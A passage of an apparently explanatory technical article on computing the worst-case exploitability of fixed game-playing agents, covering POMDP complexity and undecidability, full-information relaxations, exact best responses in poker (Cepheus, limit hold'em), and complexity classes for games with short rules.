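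Even in the NP-complete version, short certificates cannot exist for every game unless NP equals coNP. A certificate must prove that no list of moves gives a blind adversary a better than $c$ chance of success. By contrast, if the adversary can succeed with probability $c$, the list of moves that achieves this is a short proof, which anyone can check by multiplying out the probabilities.

Accepting an approximate answer doesn't make the problem easy in general. Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk showed in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* that, for several kinds of POMDP, polynomial-time algorithms are unlikely to guarantee a strategy within a constant factor, or a constant amount, of the best one. In practice, researchers often train an adversary instead. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) splits an attacker's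 best response into one POMDP per network node, but still approximates the solutions with reinforcement learning.

An attacker faces the same obstacle as the evaluator. According to Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, most likely no one can even carry out an optimal strategy with polynomial time and memory during play, however much they prepare beforehand. The exact worst case may therefore be worse than anything a real attacker could achieve. An evaluator could reasonably restrict the certificate to adversaries whose strategies have short descriptions. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* shows that this lowers the difficulty only somewhat. Evaluating a given small strategy is complete for PP, a class between NP and PSPACE, and finding the best one is complete for NP<sup>PP</sup>, which roughly means guessing a strategy and then solving a PP problem to check it.

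These results measure difficulty against the length of the state list. If the whole game tree is written out, computing a best response takes time linear in its size, but the tree can be exponentially larger than the list.

### No time limit: undecidable

No algorithm can solve every case when the number of steps is unlimited. Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999), in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning*, proved that it is undecidable whether some strategy in an infinite-horizon POMDP succeeds with probability above a given threshold. Their longer article, *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (2003), gives two conditions for the result: the horizon is infinite or indefinite, and the decision-maker has only probabilistic information about the state. Under these conditions, threshold questions are undecidable for total reward,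 with or without discounting (giving later rewards less weight), average reward, and avoiding a set of states. Approximating the best value is also undecidable when there is no discounting.

A blind adversary is enough for the proof. Its strategy is a sequence of moves, which the fixed agent processes one by one using finitely many states and private coin tosses. This makes the agent a probabilistic finite automaton, a machine that reads a string of symbols and accepts it with some probability. The adversary can succeed with probability above $c$ exactly when the automaton accepts some string with probability above $c$. *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable* (Rote, 2024) traces the first proof that the existence of such a string is undecidable to Masakazu Nasu and Namio Honda in 1969, and explains a second proof, published by Anne Condon and Richard Lipton in 1989.

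Condon and Lipton start from a simple computer with two counters. It can run any program, so no algorithm can always tell whether it will halt. They design an automaton that accepts a string with high probability only if the string is a record of a halting run, repeated many times. In game terms, the adversary submits the record and the agent checks it. The agent can check the format and the sequence of instructions with finite memory. It must also check that each counter value follows from the one before, which is harder because the values can grow too large for it to remember.

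The agent tosses coins to compare two values, each stored in the record as a block of repeated symbols. For blocks of lengths $i$ and $j$, it tosses a red coin $2i$ times, an orange coin $2j$ times, and a blue and a green coin $i+j$ times each. It needs to remember only which coins have come up heads every time. If only red or orange coins have done so, it counts a vote for "different", and if only blue or green coins have, it counts a vote for "same". Otherwise there is no vote, which is by far the most common outcome.

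If the blocks are equally long, every coin gets the same number of tosses, so the two votes are equally likely. If $i=10$ and $j=22$, the red coin must land heads 20 times in a row, while the blue and green coins must each do so 32 times. A vote for "different" is then about 2,000 times as likely as a vote for "same". The agent also tracks the difference in length modulo 12, so it can detect every difference that isn't a multiple of 12.

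A record passes if all its comparisons come out "same" and fails if they all come out "different". Nearly every attempt gives neither result, so the adversary submits the record over and over. The agent lets the adversary win at the first pass and stops it after ten fails. A true record passes and fails equally often, so it is very unlikely to fail ten times before it first passes. A false record fails at least 2,048 times as often as it passes. The adversary can therefore succeed with probability above 0.99 if the computer halts, but no strategy succeeds with probability above 0.01 if it never halts. An algorithm that could tell these cases apart would solve the halting problem.

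The agent must keep its coin tosses secret, because an adversary that saw them could choose the length of each block to suit them and get a false record accepted. With that adversary, the game reduces to an ordinary MDP, and the problem is no longer undecidable.

Making the agent small does not avoid undecidability. In a second paper, *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton* (2024), Rote constructed a fixed seven-state automaton for which the threshold question is undecidable. Only the probabilities of the starting states vary, and these correspond to the adversary's initial belief.

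The attacks in Condon and Lipton's construction, however, are too long to carry out in practice. Rote estimates that the adversary must repeat the record of an $m$-step computation about $5\cdot 4^{m^2}$ times, which for ten steps is roughly $8\times10^{60}$. The theorem rules out a general algorithm for games without a time limit, but a developer who can enforce a time limit faces the PSPACE-complete problem instead.

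### Which questions remain feasible?

With discounting, the evaluator can approximate the adversary's best payoff to any precision by ignoring everything after a certain number of steps. The risk of getting caught has the same effect in the hidden-bit game. The chance that the game is still running after 44 peeks is $0.9^{44}$, or just under 1%, so ignoring later peeks changes the answer by less than 0.01. The evaluator adds 0.01 to the adversary's computed success to get a valid bound. The discounted threshold question is still undecidable, because no approximation, however fine, can settle a case in which the true value is exactly at the threshold. Computing the approximation can also be slow, since 44 readings can form about 18 trillion different sequences.

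Without discounting, whether the adversary's best chance of success can be approximated depends on its goal. *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) notes that no algorithm can approximate the highest probability of reaching a target in every POMDP, even to within 1/3, but that the highest probability of avoiding a target forever can always be approximated. An intruder trying to cause a breach has the first kind of goal, and someone trying to keep a delivery robot from ever arriving has the second. As in the fully informed case, stopping the calculation early understates the intruder's chances. It overstates the chances of the person blocking the robot, because the robot might still arrive later, so even a calculation stopped early gives a valid lower bound on the robot's chance of arriving.

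Deciding whether the adversary has any chance of reaching a failure state is much easier. *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes* (Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger, 2009) reduces this question to finding a path in a graph. The graph has an arrow from one state to another if some adversary move can lead there with positive probability. If a path leads from the start to a failure, an adversary that picks its moves at random will follow it with positive probability, even if it sees nothing. If there is no path, even a fully informed adversary cannot cause a failure. A certificate of zero risk is therefore a list of states that includes the start, contains no failure and has no arrows leading out, and it is as easy to find and check as in the fully informed case.

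Deciding whether the adversary can succeed with probability exactly 1 takes exponential time in general. Whether it can get arbitrarily close to 1 is undecidable, as Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) explain in *Revealing POMDPs*. They study POMDPs in which each visited state has some chance of being announced to the decision-maker, and show that an algorithm can approximate the best success probability for these in exponential time.

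Fijalkow and colleagues proved that approximation is also possible if the adversary, once it knows the state, can always keep track of it. The hidden-bit game meets this condition because the bit never changes. A game also meets it if the agent privately draws one of finitely many memoryless strategies at the start and the adversary sees everything else.

### Giving the adversary full information

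An evaluator who cannot solve the POMDP can replace the adversary by one that sees the whole state, including the agent's private memory. This full-information relaxation turns the problem back into an MDP. It enlarges the set of adversary strategies, so the agent's minimum payoff can only fall:

$$g_{\text{full}}(\pi)\;\le\;g(\pi).$$

Any certificate for the fully informed case therefore also holds for the real, partly informed adversary. Verification work often assumes a fully informed adversary. *Partial-Observation Stochastic Games* (Chatterjee and Doyen, 2011) describes this as a conservative approximation with an all-powerful adversary. In *Equivalence of Games with Probabilistic Uncertainty and Partial-observation Games* (Chatterjee, Chmelik and Majumdar, 2012), the disturbances acting on a controller can likewise depend on the exact state, although the controller has only noisy sensors.

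The resulting bound can be very loose. In the hidden-bit game, a blind adversary succeeds with probability 0.50, the actual, partly informed one with probability 0.72, and a fully informed one with probability 1.00. If the agent loses 1 when the adversary guesses correctly, its guaranteed payoff is −0.72, but the relaxation proves only that it is at least −1. The agent's exploitability is zero, because it chooses the bit by tossing a fair coin and any bias would help the adversary. The relaxation can show only that the exploitability is at most 0.28. An agent that always stores a 1 loses every time and does have an exploitability of 0.28. The relaxation gives both agents the same bound because it ignores secrecy, which is the only difference between them.

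The relaxation leaves the adversary's best success probability unchanged when the adversary can learn the secret without reducing its chance of success. The guard in the earlier example inspects half the time when an intruder probes. If it instead tosses its coin once, in private, it then either inspects at every probe or resets at every probe. A fully informed intruder probes an inspecting guard, with success probability 0.4, and strikes at once against a resetting guard, with success probability 0.3, for an average of 0.35. An intruder that doesn't know the result of the toss can probe once. If the guard inspects, the intruder's success probability is 0.4. If the guard resets, the intruder learns which guard it faces and strikes, with success probability 0.3, so its average is also 0.35.

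Tighter bounds exist between these extremes. The fast informed bound, which Fijalkow and colleagues describe as a classical upper bound, assumes that the adversary learns each state one step late. In the hidden-bit game, the adversary must then survive one peek before it learns the bit, so the bound is 0.90.

Another method calculates values only on a grid of beliefs. The success probability of any fixed plan is a weighted average over the hidden states, so it is linear in the belief. The adversary's value at each belief is the highest of these lines, so it is convex. Its value between two grid points is therefore at most the weighted average of the values at those points. With grid points only at complete uncertainty and complete certainty, the bound $x$ for the hidden-bit game satisfies $x=0.9\,(0.4x+0.6)$, which gives 0.84. Adding the belief 0.8 to the grid lowers the bound to the exact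 answer, 0.72.

The verification tools PRISM and Storm use grids like this and cut off the exploration of beliefs to calculate upper and lower bounds on the value of POMDPs without discounting. The bounds are valid whenever the calculation stops, but they are not generally guaranteed to converge to the true value.

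## How is the exact worst case computed in games with hidden information?

A computer can find the exact worst case against a partly informed adversary if it can visit every history of the game once. When a game has a limited number of moves, its histories form a finite tree. The root is the start of the game, each branch is an action or a chance event, and each leaf is an ending with a payoff. The computer doesn't need a grid of beliefs, because the tree covers every belief the adversary could form.

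### A one-card betting game

Suppose the agent and the adversary each put 1 into the pot. The agent then draws a card that only it can see, which is equally likely to be a winner or a loser. If the agent checks, it takes the pot with a winner, and the adversary takes the pot otherwise. If the agent bets 1 more, the adversary can fold and give up the pot, or call by matching the bet, in which case the card determines who takes the pot as before. The fixed agent always bets with a winner, and it bluffs 60% of the time when it has a loser.

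The evaluator gives each history a weight, which is the product of the probabilities of all the chance events and agent actions in it.

| Agent's card and action | Weight | Agent's payoff if the adversary folds | Agent's payoff if the adversary calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner, bets | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | +1 | +2 |
| Loser, bets | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 | +1 | −2 |
| Loser, checks | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 | −1 (no decision) | −1 (no decision) |

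The adversary cannot tell the first two rows apart, so they belong to one information state, and the evaluator adds their weighted payoffs for each action. The adversary loses 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.8 by folding and 0.5 × 2 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.4 by calling, so its best response is to call. It also wins 0.2 from the hands in which the agent checks, so the agent's guaranteed payoff is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.20 a hand.

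An agent that bluffs with probability $p$ averages $p$ against an adversary that always folds and $(1-p)/2$ against one that always calls. The smaller of these averages is largest at $p=1/3$, where both equal 1/3. No strategy can guarantee more, because an adversary that calls two-thirds of the time limits every agent to an average of 1/3 or less. The game value is therefore 1/3, and the agent that bluffs 60% of the time has an exploitability of about 0.13.

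The full-information relaxation would mislead a developer here. An adversary that sees the card folds to every winner and calls every bluff, so the agent's expected payoff is $-p/2$. By that measure, the agent that never bluffs is best, with a guarantee of 0, compared with −1/6 for the optimal agent. Against the real adversary, which cannot see the card, the optimal agent is guaranteed 1/3, while the agent that never bluffs is still guaranteed only 0 because the adversary can fold to every bet.

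### Working from the leaves upward

When the adversary acts more than once, the evaluator must work out the adversary's last decisions first. Suppose the agent may bet 1 more after the adversary calls. The agent always makes this bet with the winning hand, and with the losing hand it bluffs again a quarter of the time.

At the second bet, the winner has weight 0.5 and the loser has weight 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075. The adversary loses 2 × 0.575 = 1.15 by folding and 3 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.075 = 1.275 by calling, so it should fold. In the hands where the agent gives up after one bluff, which have weight 0.225, the adversary wins 2 × 0.225 = 0.45. It therefore loses 1.15 − 0.45 = 0.70 by calling the first bet, less than the 0.80 it would lose by folding at once.

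The adversary's best response is to call the first bet and fold to the second, so the agent's guaranteed payoff is 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50. An evaluator who assumed that the adversary would also call the second bet would calculate the cost of the first call as 1.275 − 0.45 = 0.825 and wrongly conclude that the adversary should fold at once.

In general, let $w(z)$ be the weight of an ending $z$ and $u(z)$ the agent's payoff there. The lowest weighted payoff to which the adversary can hold the agent from information state $I$ onward is

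$$C(I)=\min_b\Big[\sum_{z}w(z)\,u(z)+\sum_{I'}C(I')\Big].$$

The first sum covers the endings that follow action $b$ without another adversary decision, and the second covers the information states where the adversary may have to act next. The guaranteed payoff $g(\pi)$ is the sum of $C(I)$ over the adversary's first decisions, plus the contribution of any endings that come before them.

The algorithm never has to calculate the adversary's beliefs. After the first bet, the adversary's probability that the agent holds the winner is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, but dividing by 0.8 would scale the costs of folding and calling by the same factor, so it would not change the adversary's choice.

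The weights also leave out the adversary's own action probabilities. This is valid if the adversary has perfect recall, meaning that it never forgets what it has seen or done, because all the histories in one of its information states then contain the same earlier adversary actions. *On the Complexity of Computing Sparse Equilibria and Lower Bounds* (2023) notes that many natural problems about such games become NP-hard without perfect recall. The fixed agent doesn't need perfect recall, because its probabilities enter the calculation only as numbers.

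The computed values of $C(I)$ also serve as a certificate. Anyone can verify them by checking, at each information state, that no adversary action gives a total below the claimed value. If every check passes, no adversary can push the agent below the claimed guarantee. Checking takes one pass over the tree, about as long as the original computation.

The computation needs to visit each history only once, so its running time is linear in the size of the tree. The tree can be exponentially larger than the game's description, so this is consistent with the fact that solving POMDPs with a time limit is PSPACE-complete.

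### The sequence form

Many histories in a large tree differ only in details that one of the players cannot see. The sequence form takes advantage of this by describing each player's strategy separately. A sequence is a list of one player's actions and the information states in which the player took them. The strategy is written as a vector with one entry per sequence, and each entry is the product of the probabilities that the strategy gives to the actions in that sequence. *Efficient Learning in Polyhedral Games via Best Response Oracles* (2023) describes this entry as the probability that the player completes the sequence if chance and the opponent make the moves that allow it.

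In the game with two bets, the agent's entry for bluffing once is 0.6. Its entry for bluffing twice is 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15, and its entry for bluffing once and then giving up is 0.45. Write $x$ for the agent's list of entries and $y$ for the adversary's. The agent's average payoff is then

$$u(\pi,\sigma)=x^{\top}Ay,$$

where the matrix $A$ holds the payoffs multiplied by the chance probabilities. This expression is linear in each list, even though the average payoff depends on products of action probabilities.

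With the agent fixed, the evaluator multiplies $x$ by $A$ once and gets one number for each adversary sequence. In the game with one bet, these numbers are 0.8 for folding, 0.4 for calling and −0.2 for the hands without a decision. The evaluator then picks the adversary's best actions as before, working backward from the last decisions, without traversing the game tree again.

Listing every strategy that picks one definite action per information state quickly becomes infeasible as games grow. Leduc poker has only 288 information states but more than $10^{86}$ such strategies, according to *Heads-Up Limit Hold’em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017). The sequence form, by contrast, grows only in proportion to the game tree, as *Game Theory Explorer* (2014), a paper on software for analysing games, points out.

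The sequence form can also be used to compute the game value, which is the best result the agent can guarantee when both players are free to choose their strategies. This computation is a linear program whose size is polynomial in the size of the game. Bowling and colleagues trace the idea to I. V. Romanovskii in 1962 and to Daphne Koller and her co-authors in the 1990s. In 2005, other researchers used it to solve Rhode Island hold'em, an invented poker game with 3.94 million information states after symmetries are removed.

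### Limit hold'em in a day

Two-player limit Texas hold'em, in which the bet sizes are fixed, has $9.17\times10^{17}$ game states. A program that examined three billion states a second would need about ten years to visit them all. Johanson and colleagues computed exact best responses in just over a day by reorganising the computation in four ways.

The first was to walk through a tree containing only public events, which are the bets and the shared cards. At each point, the program carries forward the weights of all the hands the agent might hold and returns a value for each of the up to 1,326 two-card hands the adversary might hold. The agent can't see the adversary's hand, so its action probabilities are the same against all of them, and the program looks them up once instead of up to 1,326 times. Johanson and colleagues estimated that this made the computation about 110 times faster.

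Their second improvement speeds up the comparison of hands at the end of a game. They sorted the hands by strength. For a given adversary hand, the program needs only the total weight of the weaker agent hands and of the stronger ones, and these totals change little from one adversary hand to the next in the sorted list. Two players cannot hold the same card, so the program subtracts the agent hands that contain either of the adversary's cards, then adds back the one hand that contains both, which it subtracted twice. This evaluation ran 7.7 times faster than comparing every adversary hand with every agent hand.

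Third, many deals differ only in their suits, and merging them made the public tree 21.5 times smaller. This step is exact only if the agent plays the same way in all the merged deals.

Finally, they split the tree after the first betting round into 24,570 parts that processors can solve independently. Each part took about 4.5 minutes, for a total of 76 processor-days, or just over a day on 72 processors.

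These steps introduce no approximation beyond rounding. As a check, the result for a program that always raises, a loss of 3.698 big blinds per game, matched someone else's independent calculation.

Johanson and colleagues used about ten processor-years to evaluate more than three dozen strategies. They also tested the method most competitors used to build their programs, which was to solve a simplified game that treats similar hands as identical and then use the solution in the real game. Experiments on a toy game had suggested that adding detail to the simplified game could make the resulting strategy more exploitable. In limit hold'em, they found that more detail reduced exploitability with all four simplification methods they tried.

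As the solver ran longer, its strategy's exploitability in the simplified game kept falling. In the real game, exploitability fell quickly at first and then slowly rose, so a developer who measured it only in the simplified game would not have noticed that the true worst case was getting worse.

Johanson and colleagues also found a small, unintended improvement. One program had trained on a game that paid winners 7% extra so that it would play more aggressively against weak opponents. In the real game, its strategy could lose up to 227 units, compared with 235 for the version trained on the correct payoffs. The researchers suggest that the distortion may hide some of the errors caused by simplifying the game.

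### Cepheus and the "lifetime of play" standard

In 2015, Bowling and colleagues announced Cepheus, a limit hold'em program that loses 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per game to a best response. The least exploitable competition program that Johanson and colleagues measured in 2011 could lose 135 thousandths of a big blind per game.

Cepheus learned by playing against itself. After each round, it recalculated how much better each action would have done in each information state, and it gave more probability to the actions that would have done better. *Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold’em* (Tammelin, Burch and colleagues) describes the computation, which took 68 days on 4,800 processors. The game has more than $10^{13}$ information states even after merging equivalent suits. Storing the necessary numbers would have taken 262 tebibytes (about 288 trillion bytes), but compression reduced this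 to 10.9 tebibytes.

The whole project used 900 processor-years, including work on an averaged strategy that the team later discarded because it was more exploitable. Anyone with a copy of the strategy could recompute its exploitability in less than a thousandth of that computing time, at the 2011 speed of 76 processor-days. Bowling and colleagues tested their own implementation on small games and against independent calculations for simple strategies.

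The figure of 0.986 is an average over the two seats. From the best response to each seat's strategy, we also know that Cepheus averages at least 87.7 units a game as the dealer and holds any opposing dealer to an average of at most 89.7. The dealer's game value therefore lies between these two numbers, and each of Cepheus's two strategies is exploitable by at most about 2 units a game.

Bowling and colleagues call the game "essentially weakly solved", and they justify the word "essentially" by imagining an opponent who plays a perfect best response for a lifetime. At 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, every day for 70 years, this opponent would play about 61 million hands. The result of a single hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, which gives the lifetime total a standard deviation of about 39,000. The opponent would expect to win about 60,000 big blinds but would still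 have at least a one-in-twenty chance of finishing behind, so even a lifetime of play would not reliably distinguish Cepheus from a perfect player. This puts the threshold for "essentially" solved at about one thousandth of a big blind per game.

This standard depends on how fast people play. A program playing 1,000 hands a second would finish 61 million hands in 17 hours, and a few weeks of play would reveal the weakness clearly. The best-response computation gives the 0.986 directly, regardless of how many hands are played.

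Bowling and colleagues also played Cepheus against older programs, most of them versions of the University of Alberta's Hyperborean. Each pairing lasted two million games, with each deal played twice and the seats swapped to reduce the effect of luck. Losses are in thousandths of a big blind per game.

| Program | Loss to a best response | Loss to Cepheus |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2007 | 298 | 27.4 ± 2.9 |
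| Hyperborean 2008 | 267 | 22.5 ± 2.7 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 441 | 18.9 ± 2.6 |
| Hyperborean 2010 | 135 | 10.8 ± 2.5 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106 | 8.0 ± 2.4 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 37 | 9.2 ± 2.6 |

The 2009 version did better against Cepheus than the 2008 version, but its worst-case loss was 174 units higher. Its developers solved a more detailed simplified game in separate fragments, which does not guarantee low exploitability. The 2012 program's worst-case loss was about a third of Hyperborean 2011's, but the match results did not distinguish them. An ordinary match of 100,000 games would have been even less informative, because its margin of error is about 31 units.

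### Five games with millions of information states

For years, most researchers who trained neural networks on games with hidden information had no convenient way to compute exact exploitability in any but tiny games. They measured it in games such as Leduc poker, or played matches in larger ones. Rudolph and colleagues released exp-a-spiel, a software package that computes exact exploitability in five games of intermediate size.

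In Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and Dark Hex, players cannot see each other's moves. A player who tries to take an occupied cell must choose again in the classical version and loses the turn in the "abrupt" version. In Dark Hex, each player tries to be the first to connect two opposite edges of a 3-by-3 board. In Liar's Dice, each player secretly rolls two five-sided dice, and the players take turns making rising claims about all four dice.

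| Game | Game states | Information states | First player's game value | Time for a best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice | 236 million | 15.7 million | 0.018 | 11 seconds |
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 19.9 billion | 6.0 million | 0.667 | 27 seconds |
| Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 27.1 billion | 23.3 million | 0.550 | 27 seconds |
| Dark Hex | 19.1 billion | 6.1 million | 1.000 | 47 seconds |
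| Abrupt Dark Hex | 29.3 billion | 27.3 million | 0.384 | 47 seconds |

The package uses the sequence form, which Rudolph and colleagues report is roughly 1,000 times more compact than the game trees. It converts each player's strategy into a list of sequence entries, then multiplies these lists by the payoff matrix. The matrix is too large to store, so the program generates its entries as needed. In the board games, separate threads handle the 81 possible pairs of opening moves. Finally, the program works backward from the last decisions to find both players' best responses.

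On the same machine, with 256 gigabytes of memory, OpenSpiel's general-purpose routine ran out of memory on all five games. It did finish a smaller version of Liar's Dice with four-sided dice, but took 527 seconds, compared with 0.45 seconds for exp-a-spiel.

This speed made exact exploitability a practical way to compare learning algorithms. Rudolph and colleagues tested seven algorithms on the five games. For each algorithm and game, they tried 50 settings with three random seeds each, then reran the best five settings with ten new seeds. This took 7,000 training runs and more than 345,000 processor-hours. The four algorithms inspired by game theory did not outperform the three general-purpose ones, which directly adjust a network's action probabilities towards higher reward. Rudolph and colleagues caution that four of the five games resemble one another, and that longer training or other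 settings might change the ranking.

For Dark Hex, they also found a deterministic strategy that always wins for the first player. The proof only requires computing the strategy's exact winning probability against an opponent that picks its moves uniformly at random. This opponent has a positive chance of making every possible sequence of moves, so if the winning probability is 1, no sequence of moves can beat the strategy.

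### Querying a neural agent

A neural network doesn't store its action probabilities in a table, so the evaluator has to query it at every information state where it may have to act. *NashPG* (2025), which presents a method for training such agents, describes wrapping the network so that it returns a probability for each legal action in each information state. An exact computation needs these probabilities, since recording which actions the agent picks gives only estimates of them.

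The evaluator can skip any part of the tree that the agent enters with probability zero, but networks usually give every legal action at least a small probability. A network that answers in a fraction of a millisecond can handle millions of queries. If an agent searched for a second before every move, a single copy would need more than ten months to answer 27 million queries. Bowling and colleagues left the exploitability of PsOpti4, a poker program from 2003, out of their comparison because the program acts too slowly.

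Researchers still used exact best responses in 2026, often to test training methods. Fan and Farina (2026), in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, changed how a training algorithm estimates the benefit of each action by replacing some randomly sampled future actions with averages over all possible actions. In Liar's Dice and the two abrupt board games, their agents' exact exploitability was more than 15% lower than that of tuned alternatives. Holeček and Lisý (2026), in *NashDreamer*, trained agents partly on games simulated by a learned model. In Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, one version needed only about a quarter as many real moves to match the exploitability that the same algorithm reached by the end of training without simulated games.

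Exact worst-case figures are available only for the smaller games in these studies. Holeček and Lisý computed them for a five-card version of the bidding game Goofspiel, but had to train adversaries instead for the 13-card version and for Battleship on a 5-by-5 board. Fan and Farina tested their agents for the Chinese card game Dou Dizhu and for no-limit hold'em only in matches against other programs.

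## Why does exact computation fail in very large games?

Exact methods need at least one step for every state or information state, and a large game has far more of these than any computer could visit. The linear program for a fully informed adversary takes time polynomial in the number of states, but it is useful only if the states can be listed. Go is defined by a few pages of rules, or by a simulator that takes a position and a move and returns the next position, rather than by a list of its positions.

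*The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* (Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 1998) gives a small example of such a description. It describes a beach with two yes-or-no facts, whether there is a moat and whether there is a sandcastle, which make four possible states. Its rules list the effect of each action on each fact. For instance, building the castle works half the time with a moat and a quarter of the time without one. A similar description with 30 facts could still fit on a few pages but would cover about a billion states, and one with 100 facts would cover about $10^{30}$.

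### Counting the states

Johanson (2013), in *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games*, counted the information states in the games of the Annual Computer Poker Competition. The table adds his figure for chess and John Tromp's 2016 count for Go. The last column assumes a machine that handles $10^{18}$ states per second, roughly the rate at which the fastest supercomputers perform arithmetic operations.

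| Game | Size | Time to visit everything once |
|---|---|---|
| Limit hold'em | 3.2 × 10<sup>14</sup> information states | 0.3 milliseconds |
| Chess | about 10<sup>47</sup> states | 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> years |
| No-limit hold'em, 2009 rules | 1.4 × 10<sup>48</sup> information states | 4 × 10<sup>22</sup> years |
| No-limit hold'em, 2010 rules | 6.4 × 10<sup>161</sup> information states | 2 × 10<sup>136</sup> years |
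| Go | 2.1 × 10<sup>170</sup> legal positions | 7 × 10<sup>144</sup> years |

If each of the roughly $10^{80}$ atoms in the observable universe were such a machine, no-limit hold'em under the 2010 rules would still take $2\times10^{56}$ years, while the universe is about $1.4\times10^{10}$ years old. Merging hands that differ only in their suits makes the game about 23 times smaller, which is far too little to make the computation feasible. A certificate with one number per information state would also need far more entries than there are atoms to store them.

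The two no-limit games differ only in their two blinds and the stack size, all of which the competitors multiplied by 50 in 2010. A stack was still worth 200 big blinds, but because players may bet any whole number of dollars, they now had up to 20,000 bet sizes to choose from instead of 400. This change multiplied the number of information states by more than $10^{113}$.

Johanson's program counted the larger game's states in nearly two days without visiting them individually. The legal bets depend only on how much money a player has left, the bet they face and whether they can check, so the program could merge all betting histories that agree on these points. That left about 400 million combinations of stack and bet to track. The same shortcut does not work for a best response, because the agent's choices and the probabilities of the hands it might hold can both depend on the whole betting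 history.

Fixing the agent shrinks the search, but a very large game still has far too many possible games to search. Suppose each player makes 40 moves and always has 30 to choose from. There are then $30^{80}$, or about $10^{118}$, possible games. If the agent is deterministic, only the adversary's choices vary, which leaves the square root of that number, $30^{40}$, or about $10^{59}$.

A huge number of states doesn't always make a game hard. In Nim, players take turns removing tokens from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last token wins. A game with 100 heaps of up to a million tokens has about $10^{600}$ positions. Yet Demaine and Hearn explain in *Playing Games with Algorithms* that a player can play perfectly by doing a short calculation on the heap sizes, written in binary. Complexity theory gives strong reasons to think that evaluators have no similar shortcut that works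 for every game and every agent.

### Deterministic agents and winning lines

Some games involve no chance and last a number of moves polynomial in the length of their rules. In such games, deciding whether the adversary has a winning line against a deterministic agent that computes each move in polynomial time is NP-complete.

The problem is in NP because a checker can verify a winning line by playing the adversary's moves, running the agent to get its replies and confirming that the adversary wins. Hidden information makes no difference if the starting position is known, because the adversary can work out everything the agent conceals.

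The problem is as hard as any in NP because a satisfiability problem can be written as a game of this kind. In a game with 100 switches and 400 rules, the adversary sets the switches one at a time while the agent passes, and the adversary wins if the final settings obey all 400 rules. The adversary can therefore win exactly when the satisfiability problem has a solution. The earlier switch game needed only about 80,000 states because the adversary had to satisfy one rule. Here each state has to record every switch set so far, so there are $2^{100}$ final states alone.

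The difficulty can also come from the agent rather than the game. Suppose the adversary sets the 100 switches, and the agent, a small neural network, then either resigns or plays on and wins. The network has one neuron for each rule. Each neuron subtracts the number of its rule's conditions that hold from 1, and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The output is therefore 1 if the rule is broken and 0 if it is obeyed. The agent resigns only when every output is 0, so to make it resign, the adversary must find switch settings that obey every rule, which is the satisfiability problem.

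This network has just 400 neurons. If each rule involves three switches and the rules are drawn at random, a random setting satisfies all of them with probability $(7/8)^{400}$, or about $6\times10^{-24}$. Random testing would almost certainly never find a setting that makes the agent resign, even if millions existed.

If an agent of this kind is exploitable, there is always a short proof that it is. If every unexploitable agent also had a short certificate, NP would equal coNP. But these results describe the worst case. Modern solvers handle many satisfiability problems with millions of variables, and a trained network need not be as hard to certify as one designed to encode a puzzle.

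### Chance and randomising agents

"Games Against Nature" (Papadimitriou, 1985) studies a game in which a player and random coin tosses take turns setting switches. The player sees each toss before setting the next switch, and the problem is to decide whether the player can satisfy all the rules with probability at least one half. This problem is PSPACE-complete, as described in *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms* (Feigenbaum, 1998). The version in which a strategic opponent replaces the coin tosses is also PSPACE-complete.

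Fixing the agent therefore doesn't lower the complexity class if the agent randomises or the game involves chance. This is true even for a very simple agent, such as the one in Papadimitriou's game, which tosses a fair coin for every move.

An opponent that moves at random is as hard to beat with certainty as a perfect one, because its moves may happen to be the best replies. Rudolph and colleagues used the same fact in their proof for Dark Hex. Papadimitriou's theorem extends the hardness result to the case where the adversary's required probability of winning is one half.

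Polynomial memory is enough to solve the problem, as in a POMDP with a time limit. The computer takes the best value at each of the adversary's moves and the average at each coin toss.

Approximating the answer can be as hard as computing it exactly. Feigenbaum reports that any problem in PSPACE can be turned into a coin-toss game of this kind with $n$ switches, in which the adversary's best chance of success is either 1 or less than $2^{-\sqrt n}$. With 10,000 switches, $2^{-\sqrt n}$ is below $10^{-30}$. Unless P equals PSPACE, no polynomial-time method can always distinguish an agent that loses every game to a best response from one that almost never loses.

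Fixing the agent still lowers the complexity class in games with hidden information, such as poker. Feigenbaum reports that if both players are free to choose their strategies and have perfect recall, solving a polynomial-length game is complete for EXPTIME, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. With the agent fixed, the problem is in PSPACE, because the computation from the leaves upward can explore the adversary's information states one branch at a time, adding up the weights of the hidden histories as it goes.

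### Longer games

The complexity classes are higher for games without a limit on length. Demaine and Hearn list chess, checkers and Go on boards of any size as EXPTIME-complete, while one-player puzzles without a length limit, such as the sliding-block game Rush Hour, are often PSPACE-complete. Playing against a fixed deterministic agent with a polynomial amount of memory turns a two-player game into such a puzzle.

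When chance is involved, Littman and colleagues show that solving an MDP with a short description is EXPTIME-complete, or PSPACE-complete if the number of actions is polynomial. Both problems are in P if the states are listed. The table compares the complexity classes for turn-based games with short rules in which both players see everything.

| Length of game | Randomness | Both players free | Agent fixed |
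|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | None | PSPACE-complete | NP-complete |
| Polynomial | Chance or a randomising agent | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Unlimited | None | EXPTIME-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Unlimited | Chance or a randomising agent | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete |

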